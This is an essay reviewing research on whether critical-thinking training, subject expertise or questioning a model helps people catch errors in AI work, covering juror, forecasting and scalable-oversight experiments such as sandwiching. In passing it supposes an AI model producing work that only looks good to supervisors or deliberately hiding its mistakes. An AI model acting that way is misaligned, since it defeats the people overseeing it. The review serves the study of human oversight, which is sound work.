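Most of the results behind the average of 0.30 came from tests such as the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which gives people short passages and asks whether a conclusion follows, what an argument assumes, or whether a reason is strong. A typical question might describe a town that lowered its speed limit and had fewer accidents the next year, then ask whether the lower limit must have been the cause. To be fair to everyone, the test has to supply all the information needed for the answer. Answering its questions is therefore like spotting a visible error, such as the two conflicting limits in the forklift clause. A question that depended on knowing which liabilities a court will let a firm exclude would not suit such a test, even if the answer mattered a great deal to the firm.

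The test also gives a hint, since anyone who reads "does this conclusion follow?" knows that it may not, and knows what kind of fault to look for. A doctor's letter or a contract drafted by an AI model comes without such a question.

A gain in test scores may still carry over in part to catching real errors, depending on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and, generously, that it exists entirely because better reasoning causes better checking. A gain of 0.30 standard deviations on the test would then produce a gain of 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09 standard deviations, in checking, which would move an average reviewer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

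Gains are larger on tests tied to the subject of the course. Abrami and colleagues found an average gain of 0.57 on such tests, or 0.40 counting only standardised ones. These averages come from different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Schoute and Alexander single out two studies that gave the same students both kinds of test. In one, students in a redesigned physics course improved more than those in the ordinary course on a test of critical thinking about electricity and magnetism, but not on a general test. The other study, in political science, also found more improvement on the subject-specific test. Yet across the 45 studies in their review, general and subject-specific tests showed benefits about equally often, and they conclude that they cannot tell from it whether critical thinking transfers.

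*Easier Said Than Taught* (Yang, 2026), a review of research on college students, concludes more definitely that teaching within a subject promotes near transfer, but that far transfer remains elusive. One study it covers taught physics students to compare their data with a model and improve their experiments. After the instructions to do so stopped, these students were still far more likely than others to revise their work, and four times as likely to notice and explain a limitation of a physical model. Reviewers need this kind of lasting critical habit, but the researchers observed it only in physics students working within their own subject.

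### How knowledge makes general rules usable

Willingham argues that knowledge of a subject supports thinking, partly by helping people recognise what type of problem they face. Most people understand that 20 throws of a pair of dice are better evidence than two of whether the dice are loaded. Yet the same people will conclude from two poor grades that a student is bad at mathematics, without noticing that two tests are also a small sample. Someone who has marked thousands of tests has seen grades vary and is more likely to notice this. Experience also helps with unusual problems, because they often have familiar parts that a person can solve from memory.

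Knowledge also frees up working memory, the limited mental space in which people hold and combine information. A chess expert sees a king, a rook and three pawns in a corner as one defensive position, whereas a beginner has to keep track of five pieces. Similarly, a contract lawyer might read half a page as "a standard cap with the usual exceptions" and have attention left to notice an unusual phrase. The manager, who still has to work out what each sentence means, can easily forget the first limit before reaching the second. Lack of knowledge may therefore make even visible errors harder to find.

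Finally, someone who remembers a rule and sees that it applies may still need subject knowledge to use it. Willingham's example is again the rule about matching control groups. A researcher running an experiment on learning might balance the groups for sex, but would need to know the research on learning and memory to decide whether they should also match in intelligence or the ability to concentrate. Anyone checking an AI model's summary of a drug trial faces the same difficulty. Suppose the groups had similar ages and weights, but more people in one group had weak kidneys, and the kidneys clear the drug from the body. A layperson who asked whether the groups were comparable might look at the ages and weights and be satisfied.

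In *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work* (2014), André Tricot and John Sweller argue that everything of educational value that people learn from instruction is specific to a subject. They claim that knowledge in long-term memory explains most, and perhaps all, of the differences in acquired performance that others attribute to general skill. In their view, experts do well because they remember many cases, which lets them recognise a problem and its solution without much strain on working memory. Tricot and Sweller report finding no general thinking strategy that has passed a randomised trial that varies one thing at a time and measures far transfer, and they challenge their opponents to produce one.

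Their challenge is fair, because a course that mixes general advice with examples, discussion and extra attention from teachers could raise scores for many reasons. But a lack of trials that meet a strict standard is weaker evidence against generic teaching than good trials that found no effect. It supports the conclusion that nobody has proved generic teaching works, which is roughly Willingham's view. He does note that people who stay in school longer score better on intelligence tests, though this could reflect many specific skills.

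### Evidence that some rules do travel

The best evidence against Tricot and Sweller comes from the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, who taught people the law of large numbers, the principle behind the dice example. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett gave some people a short explanation of the rule, some worked examples, and some both. Each kind of training made people more likely to use statistical reasoning on everyday problems, and the two together worked best. People who saw the rule applied to one type of problem improved about as much on other types as on that type.

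These people knew they were in a study of reasoning, so in a further experiment the researchers hid the purpose. They telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and some at the end, and presented the call as a survey about sport. One question was why baseball players often have batting averages of .450 after two weeks, when nobody finishes the season that high. A statistical answer is that two weeks is too short to be a reliable guide. On some of the questions, students at the end of the course were more likely to give statistical answers, even though they had no hint to use what they had learned in class.

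Training in statistical reasoning carried over to a new subject, but less so after two weeks. Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, trained people on examples from either sport or ability testing. When tested immediately, they did equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they did better in the area they had trained in, but they still outperformed untrained people in the other area.

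Which rules people learn also matters. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in chemistry improved none of the types of reasoning they tested. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, and most everyday problems involve the same kind of evidence. This looks more like Thorndike's shared elements than a general improvement in thinking, but the shared element is an abstract rule, which can be useful in many subjects.

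The law of large numbers is unusually easy to carry over to new subjects, however, because most people already have some grasp of it and know enough about sport or exams to apply it there. The same training might help a manager doubt an AI model's claim that three patients' recoveries show a drug works. It would not help with the forklift clause, which doesn't involve a sample.

College seems to improve critical thinking more broadly. Huber and Kuncel (2015), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, pooled studies of students' progress and found that both their skills and their willingness to think critically improved substantially over a normal time at college. Some of this improvement may come with age. Huber and Kuncel also found that college-wide programmes to promote critical thinking do not necessarily add to the gains in the long run. If so, ordinary study of a subject may account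 for most of the improvement.

Debiasing trials come closer to what a reviewer needs, because they train people to resist particular errors of judgement instead of teaching reasoning in general. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015), people played a computer game or watched a video about biases such as confirmation bias. A single session reduced the biases, even on types of problem the training had not covered, and most of the reduction remained at least two months later. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the video.

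Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The timetable determined whether students did the case before or after the training, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis. Assignment by timetable is less reliable than random assignment, but the trained students applied a general habit to an unfamiliar technical decision without a prompt, which most of the fortress readers failed to do.

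Reviewers could also use a system for sorting and constructing questions, which some of the more than 900 twelfth-grade pupils learned in a chemistry trial described by Clearing House Unterricht. When pupils then examined claims about topics such as a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice, those with the training asked far more complex and critical questions than those without it. The trial did not measure whether they could tell which claims were false.

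Edward Glaser ran one of the earliest experiments on teaching critical thinking. He concluded in 1941 that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs transferred best, while skill in applying the methods of reasoning was limited by how much a person knew of the relevant facts. Most of these later results fit his conclusion.

### Training people to check AI work

None of these trials asked people to check AI output, and most of the participants were school pupils or students. Still, the trials suggest that general training might make the manager more willing to doubt a well-written clause and look for evidence against it. That could uncover even a knowledge-dependent error if the manager doubted the right sentence and followed up with a search.

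A checklist is a simpler option that follows from Gick and Holyoak's result. If people often have the right idea but fail to use it, the checklist can act as the hint. The item "Compare every figure with every other figure" would lead the manager to the conflicting limits, and anyone could have written it. "Check whether the law lets you exclude liability for injury" would lead to the worse error, but only someone who knew contract law would think to include it. The manager would then be using a lawyer's knowledge without having learned it, and could not catch any error the lawyer had not foreseen.

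Training could also do harm, because a person who has learned to look for faults may wrongly reject more sound work. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones. If a course raised those rates to 66% and 12%, and the model were right 75% of the time, the reviewer would correct 15 more errors in every 1,000 answers but also overturn 15 more right answers, for no net change. If the model were right 95% of the time, the reviewer would correct three more errors and overturn 19 more right answers. The extra suspicion would still raise the reviewer's score on a test in which most of the arguments are flawed.

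To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to give adults a mixture of sound and faulty AI work some weeks after a course, without saying which faults to look for, and record how often they caught the faulty work and how often they rejected the sound work. They would also need a comparison group that had spent the same time learning the subject. The forklift firm has to choose between a day of training in critical thinking and a day in contract law, and none of these trials compared the two by how many errors reviewers caught afterward.

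## Studies comparing experts, outsiders and laypeople

Researchers can measure what subject knowledge adds, without having to teach it, by giving the same task to specialists, able people from other fields and beginners. The able outsiders should do nearly as well as the specialists if general skill matters most, but little better than the beginners if subject knowledge matters most.

Most of these studies asked people to produce something, such as a plan or an experiment, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people can check someone else's work. Studies of jurors are more direct evidence, because a juror has to judge an expert's work without being able to do it.

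### What experts notice

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore came from recognising groups of pieces that often occur together, not from a better general memory. Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level. Later experiments with more players confirmed the main result, although masters kept a small advantage on random boards.

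Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) found a similar difference in physics. They asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, putting those with springs in one pile and those with sloping surfaces in another. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law that solved them, so a spring problem and a slope problem could go together if both required the conservation of energy. Both groups made about the same number of piles, so the doctoral students weren't just sorting more finely.

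A reviewer who sorts cases by appearance will compare an AI answer with the wrong ones. To check the forklift clause, the manager might look up other forklift contracts, many of which could contain the same invalid term. A lawyer would see the clause as an attempt to avoid liability for injury, and might think of a case about a car park or a gym. The National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* concludes from such research that experts' knowledge changes what they notice and how they organise it, and that general abilities and strategies alone do not set experts apart.

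No one in either experiment was asked to find a mistake. The experiments also compared people who differed in two ways, since a doctoral student in physics has both learned physics and spent years practicing solving hard problems.

### Able people outside their field

James Voss and colleagues (1983) separated subject knowledge from general reasoning skill by including experts in other fields. As Schunn and Anderson describe in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999), participants imagined that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and explained how they would raise production. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists with other specialities, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

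Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few broad solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates went almost straight to long lists of concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument. The chemists' scientific training therefore gave them no visible advantage on a political problem.

The comparison is a little unfair to the chemists, because the undergraduates were studying the subject. Good general reasoning might have helped the chemists match students who knew more about it. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may instead have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them here, as can happen with the rule about matching control groups.

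Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, chose a task closer to the outsiders' own work. He asked people to design a study comparing what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, Pepsi and a shop's own brand. He reports that experienced researchers who knew nothing about taste still split the problem into parts and tackled them in a sensible order, which helped them outperform novices. But other specialists rated the designs by specialists in the senses as much better. Schunn and Anderson describe the outsiders' designs as perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

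This kind of failure is a serious problem for oversight by general reasoning. An outsider who can produce a logical design without seeing that it won't work could probably also approve such a design from an AI model. Schraagen did not test this, however, and people sometimes see faults in another person's plan that they would miss in their own.

### Which scientific skills carried over

Schunn and Anderson made the most detailed comparison. They studied four psychologists who specialised in memory, six who worked in other areas, mainly social psychology, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of psychologists had published about equally often, but the specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

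All participants had up to 40 minutes to decide which of two theories explained the spacing effect, the finding that people remember things better if they spread out their study sessions. According to the context theory, a person's surroundings and mood change over time, so spaced sessions tie a memory to more varied conditions, and one of these is more likely to match the conditions of the test. According to the frequency theory, the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the information, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long.

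Participants tested the theories by running simulated experiments on a computer. They could vary six things, including the gap between sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test. They predicted the results, saw a table of outcomes and could then design another experiment. Schunn and Anderson had programmed the simulation so that the context theory was false and the frequency theory mostly fitted the results.

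| What participants did | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | All | All | 64% of those with higher maths scores, 6% of the rest |
| Followed basic rules for choosing values to test | Always | Always | Broke them about a third of the time |
| Used evidence to support conclusions about both theories | All | All | More than a third relied only on opinion for at least one |
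| Told real interactions between factors from random noise | Well | Well | Not at all |
| Kept gaps and delays in the same range, where the theories could be tested | Always | Often failed | Often failed |
| Rejected the false theory | All | Far fewer | Far fewer |

The first four rows show skills that carried over from other areas of psychology. Most bright students did not have these skills, and students with higher maths scores did only slightly better overall. The skills therefore came from doing research, and not just from intelligence. When reading results, however, students were not significantly worse at seeing whether a single factor, such as a longer delay, had an effect.

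Students found interactions much harder to identify. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a longer gap helps more after a long delay. Students sometimes reported the real interactions, but they reported imaginary ones (false alarms, in oversight terms) so often that their answers did not separate the two.

The skills that did not carry over depended on facts about memory. The specialists knew that results often differ with the type of test, so they were more likely to vary the test type. They also knew which gaps and delays would distinguish between the theories. On average, the other psychologists did no better than the students on these skills.

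Interpreting the tables is the part of the task most like checking an AI's output. Suppose an AI model writes a paper about memory and claims that its results show an interaction. A social psychologist could probably judge whether the numbers support the claim, but an ordinary student probably could not. If the model had tested gaps of a few minutes and delays of 20 days, however, the experiment would be a poor test of the frequency theory even if every step from the data to the conclusion were sound, and the social psychologist might not realise this.

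The general skills also did not guarantee the right answer, since many of the other psychologists failed to reject the context theory. But they were better than the students at noticing results that did not fit the frequency theory, so they were slower to accept it.

The study had four psychologists in one group and six in the other, so it could easily have missed differences between them. Both groups had also trained in the same discipline. Schunn and Anderson reply that social and memory psychologists attend different conferences, publish in different journals and use many different methods. But the two fields are still much closer than chemistry and Soviet studies, which may be why skills carried over in this study and not in Voss's.

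Schunn and Anderson also think earlier research made expertise look more specific to a field than it is. Chess players and physics teachers usually face familiar kinds of problem and can rely on recognising them. Scientists work on unsolved problems, where recognition helps less and general methods help more. This suggests that general skill can help in overseeing AI research, as long as the reviewer is a trained researcher.

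Examples from other professions are less encouraging. Willingham reports in American Educator that neurologists do not diagnose heart cases well, although they do better than novices. Few people have more practice in general reasoning than professional philosophers, but he adds that irrelevant details, such as the wording or order of questions, sway them too.

### Fact-checkers who left the page

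The best-known success for generalists comes from a study of how people judge websites. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates decide whether to trust sites on subjects such as bullying and the minimum wage.

In one task, participants compared articles from two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and most of the students preferred the College's.

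The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and read it closely. They gave weight to official-looking logos, web addresses ending in ".org" and lists of references, all of which anyone can imitate. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It helped the fact-checkers reach better answers in much less time.

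This result is important for oversight because the task was checking and the fact-checkers were not experts on bullying or wages. The study shows that knowing where to look can help more than careful reading and a doctorate. It doesn't show that generalists can beat specialists in the specialists' own subject, because the historians weren't experts on those topics either. A paediatrician would have known the difference between the two organisations without a search. Fact-checkers also arguably have a subject of their own, since they know a lot about search results, lobby groups and how organisations disguise themselves.

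Lateral reading depends on trustworthy independent sources that have already covered the claim. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to search online while judging recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe the false ones, partly because some searches returned unreliable pages that repeated the claim. Most of these people were not trained fact-checkers, and someone who ignored the weaker results could have judged the articles better.

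The fact-checkers were finding out who was behind a page, but the manager already knows that an AI model wrote the clause, and the model's reputation is little help in judging one sentence of it. The manager could still read laterally about the law behind the clause, because courts, regulators and law firms have written about it. That wouldn't work for a new result in mathematics or an unpublished analysis of the firm's accounts, because nobody will have written about them.

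### Forecasters and specialists

Generalists have also done well at predicting political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they were hardly more accurate in their own speciality than outside it, and that simple rules, such as predicting more of the same, often beat them. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates who had read only a short summary of each topic. Some knowledge improved predictions, but knowledge beyond that of a well-informed reader added little.

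Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which teams answered forecasting questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. A training session of under an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10%. It taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The most accurate 2% of volunteers became known as "superforecasters", and most of them stayed accurate in later years.

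In one comparison, the project's best combined forecasts had about 35% less error than those of intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) shows that much of this gap, which people often cite as proof that amateurs beat specialists, came from the method of combining forecasts. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, in which people trade on outcomes, while the volunteers' came from a statistical method that weighted and adjusted their answers. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive because the analysts could use classified information.

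In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists about threats to humanity and about nearer events. When it scored the nearer questions in 2025, it also found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but the specialists were less wrong about AI. For example, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting from how often something has happened before works badly when a field is changing fast.

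Specialists have the smallest advantage where they get poor feedback. A chess player learns within minutes that a move was bad, while a political commentator may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right and can usually explain a failure away. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has regular patterns and they get enough opportunity to learn them. Much of medicine and engineering meets both conditions better than political forecasting does.

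Assigning a probability to an event resembles judging whether an AI model's prediction is plausible. If a model predicted that a government would almost certainly fall within a month, a trained generalist could compare this with how often governments fall. The tournaments don't show that generalists can find the faulty step in a technical argument. The forecasters also had days to gather news from independent sources, and their best results came from averaging many people's forecasts, while one manager normally approves a contract.

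### Whether jurors notice flawed research

Laypeople regularly have to judge expert work in court. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping out unreliable science. The Court also expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect jurors from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has tested these assumptions for about 30 years, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

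McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave people eligible for jury service a written harassment case in which an expert described a study of how men behaved towards a woman after seeing sexualised advertisements. Each person read one of four versions of the study. The sound version had a control group of men who saw ordinary advertisements. The second version had no control group. The third had a confound, because one woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so a difference between the interviewers could explain the result. In the fourth, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the outcome.

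Jurors rated the expert's evidence lower when the control group was missing, but not significantly lower because of the confound or the biased interviewer. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. Kovera's later review lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise. That understates how well jurors did in this experiment, though in other experiments they noticed a missing control group only in some circumstances. In one of those, the jurors who noticed were those who enjoy effortful thinking, which is some evidence that a habit of thinking critically helps.

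A follow-up with 223 people in southern California suggests that jurors noticed the details behind the other flaws but did not mark the study down for them. In a child abuse case, the defence expert described a study of whether misleading questions distort children's memories. In the version with a confound, the misleading questions were all about minor details and the neutral ones were all about central events. Again, jurors marked the study down only for lacking a control group. Yet 86% of those who read the version with a confound could later identify how the questions had differed, and 90% of those who read about the biased interviewer knew that she had been told what results to expect.

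Most jurors had therefore taken in the facts that made the study unsound, but had not treated them as a reason to doubt it. Recognizing the flaw required some knowledge of research methods. That knowledge applies in many subjects, so a good critical thinking course might teach it. However, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the questions offered two answers to choose from, which may have helped jurors remember the facts.

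Judges and lawyers did no better, although weighing arguments is their profession. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked judges whether they would admit research like that in the harassment case. They would have admitted 17% of the sound versions, 11% of those with no control group, 17% of those with a confound and 24% of those with a biased interviewer. Averaged across the three flaws, they rejected flawed research about as often as sound research, at 83% each. Reviewers who reject sound and flawed work equally often improve on accepting everything only if more than half of the work is flawed. Judges can also exclude evidence for legal reasons unrelated to research design, so the flaws may have had little room to affect their decisions.

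Lawyers were even less selective. When Kovera and colleagues gave them the same materials, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whether or not the research was sound. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. If the test had included only flawed studies, the lawyers would have seemed excellent at detecting errors.

Some signs of quality are easier to recognise. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested how people with doctorates and laypeople judged short research summaries, with about 90 people in each of four groups. Both trusted studies of about 1,000 people more than studies of about ten, which fits the earlier evidence that the law of large numbers carries over well. Only those with doctorates placed more trust in replications,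 which repeat an earlier study, and in meta-analyses. Neither placed more trust in studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

None of these signs changed participants' judgments of the suspect's guilt, even though every summary pointed towards innocence. People could tell that one study was more reliable than another without letting this affect their decision. A reviewer of AI work could fail in the same way, by noticing that a claim is based on ten patients but approving the report anyway.

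These experiments copy only part of a jury's work. Most participants read a summary on their own, while real jurors discuss the case, and Hans's *Juries Judging Science* treats group deliberation as a separate part of how juries reach decisions. Jurors also have to rely on what they hear in court, while a manager checking an AI draft can search online, as the fact-checkers did. The jury results are therefore best read as evidence about judging work without outside sources.

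### What an opposing expert adds

A second expert could point out a flaw that jurors cannot find themselves. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a written trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, which was either ordinary opposing testimony or a criticism of the defence expert's methods.

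Jurors who heard any opposing expert became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, whereas a useful opponent would have reduced their trust in the flawed research and left their trust in the sound research mostly intact. They gave more guilty verdicts whether the defence research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opponent had discussed its methods. They rated the scientific quality of the sound research higher than that of the flawed research only when the opponent had discussed methods, and even then the difference was marginal.

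The break-even condition implies that general scepticism lowers accuracy when most work is sound. If an AI model is right 95% of the time on two-option questions, a reviewer who overturns a tenth of its answers at random lowers accuracy to 86%. If a critic makes the reviewer twice as suspicious, so that they overturn a fifth of the answers, accuracy falls to 77%.

Other ways of presenting criticism worked better. Kovera's Association for Psychological Science review describes an experiment in which cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors recognise a missing control group. Similar questioning did not help them recognise that a psychological test was unreliable, or that a study did not measure what it was supposed to. In another experiment, jurors became more discerning after an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through a study's flaws and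 show how each one undermined the study's conclusions.

The successful critic explained why each flaw mattered, which jurors in the child-abuse case had failed to see. That explanation required an expert who understood the research, and most of the lawyers Kovera surveyed would not have known which flaws to raise. Researchers who want two AI systems to argue before a human judge hope the opposing system can provide such explanations, but it would have to help the judge tell good work from bad, not just create doubt about both.

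## Experiments in which non-experts question or fact-check a model

Unlike jurors, who have to listen to an expert in silence, people using an AI model can question it at length and fact-check its answers. Several research teams have tested how much this helps people with questions outside their own knowledge. The researchers know the right answers, so they can compare people's final accuracy with the deference baseline, which here is the model's own accuracy.

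### Sandwiching

Researchers who test an oversight method need a way to tell when it has failed. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks on which a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the results. If they find mistakes, the researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method reliable enough for non-experts to succeed on a new task the first time, without needing the experts.

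Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with many outdated and false claims. People with no medical training might try to get only good advice from it by asking the same question in many ways and keeping the advice that doesn't change, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

A commenter on the proposal thought the most likely failure was work that only looks good to the people supervising it. Sandwiching can expose this failure, but only while some experts know more than the model.

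### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the idea. The researchers hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, who answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chat model and another 100 without it. The first task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, from school to professional level. The second, QuALITY, gave people five minutes to answer a question about a short story of about 5,000 words. That was too little time to read the story, but they could search the text, and the model had all of it.

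| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four such people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model at its best. They also did much better than people working alone.

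Much of what the participants did looks like general critical thinking. They asked the model for definitions and separate facts before asking for an answer, and one participant said this helped them avoid believing false answers. They asked whether each option was true or false, using a new conversation for each, and compared the replies. They also learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. In the reading task, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

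The experiment was small, and the table leaves out one participant from each task. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without the model, which broke the rule that participants must know less than the model. The others saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely do, although their accuracy barely improved over time. They were also too confident. When the four people's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence on the exam questions, that answer was right 81% of the time.

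### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the success on exam questions. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not.

People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The extra questions may not have done harm, since people probably talk for longer when a question is hard. But if cross-examining the model had produced the right answers, longer conversations might have gone with better results. The pattern fits the idea that many right answers came from people who already knew them or took the model's word.

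By a rough calculation, this strategy alone would have given people an accuracy of about 76%, close to the 75.4% they achieved. People alone got 57.2% of the four-option exam questions right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed another 14% correctly. The calculation assumes that they kept the 43% they knew and accepted the model's direct answers, which were also right 57.2% of the time, on the rest. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation also assumes that people can always tell whether they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they find easy and hard. Still, people could have beaten the model by this much without judging the quality of anything it told them.

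This strategy stops working as models improve, because the person's own answers add nothing if a model can already answer everything in the person's 43%. The reading task is better evidence for real checking, because Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and its success. But those people lacked time rather than training, and they could consult the source.

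According to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, specialists scored about 65% in their own fields on GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, while experts from other fields, who knew very little of the subject, scored 34%. The outsiders could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

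The non-experts had to find an answer rather than check one, and a reviewer who cannot find the right answer might still notice that an explanation makes no sense. AI models now outperform the specialists too. When the testing company Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the questions, three models had scored about 95% (Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, September 2026). Sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model, and few still do on such questions, so it now works only if researchers grade with answers they already hold.

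### Questioning a model about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that people could not succeed by relying on what they already knew. They asked 192 online participants four two-option questions each, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

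Everyone first gave their best guess, then questioned the model and answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. Their instructions covered the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking for facts first and starting new conversations to cross-examine the model.

Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% on their first guesses to 71% on their final answers, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers. The promise of a bonus made no measurable difference.

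The 192 participants gave 768 answers, and in 192 of those cases the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% means about 545 right answers, so they must also have turned about 103 of the model's 576 right answers into wrong ones, a false alarm rate of about 18%. Their catch rate was 2.1 times their false alarm rate, but breaking even with a model that is right 75% of the time takes a ratio of 3. With the same catch rate, they would have needed a false alarm rate below 12.5% to beat the model. Their review would still have been worthwhile where a missed error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

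Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement from questioning the model did not differ significantly between the two groups. Those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the other 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. None of this required knowledge of law or medicine, so these 40 conversations are the experiment's best evidence for general critical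 thinking.

They amount to 21% of the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues did not analyse the roughly 103 cases in which people abandoned a right answer, so it is unclear how often a contradiction misled people. A model can contradict itself while defending a true claim. The method would also fail if the model's mistakes were consistent or if it deliberately hid them.

One participant's approach worked unusually well when Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate it, raising the model's accuracy on new questions from 75% to 84.9%. This participant had very long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues think the gain came mainly from giving the model more steps to reconsider its answer. Newer models that reason at length before answering may already get much of this benefit without a person.

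### Do good reasoners catch more errors?

After the questions, the same people took four reasoning tests without AI. One tested numeracy, with problems about probabilities and percentages. Another used trick questions, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if all but eight of 15 die. The third was a puzzle about moving blocks around a grid. In the last, they judged whether the conclusion followed in each of 24 short arguments, such as "All animals have hairs. Carpets have hairs. Carpets are animals."

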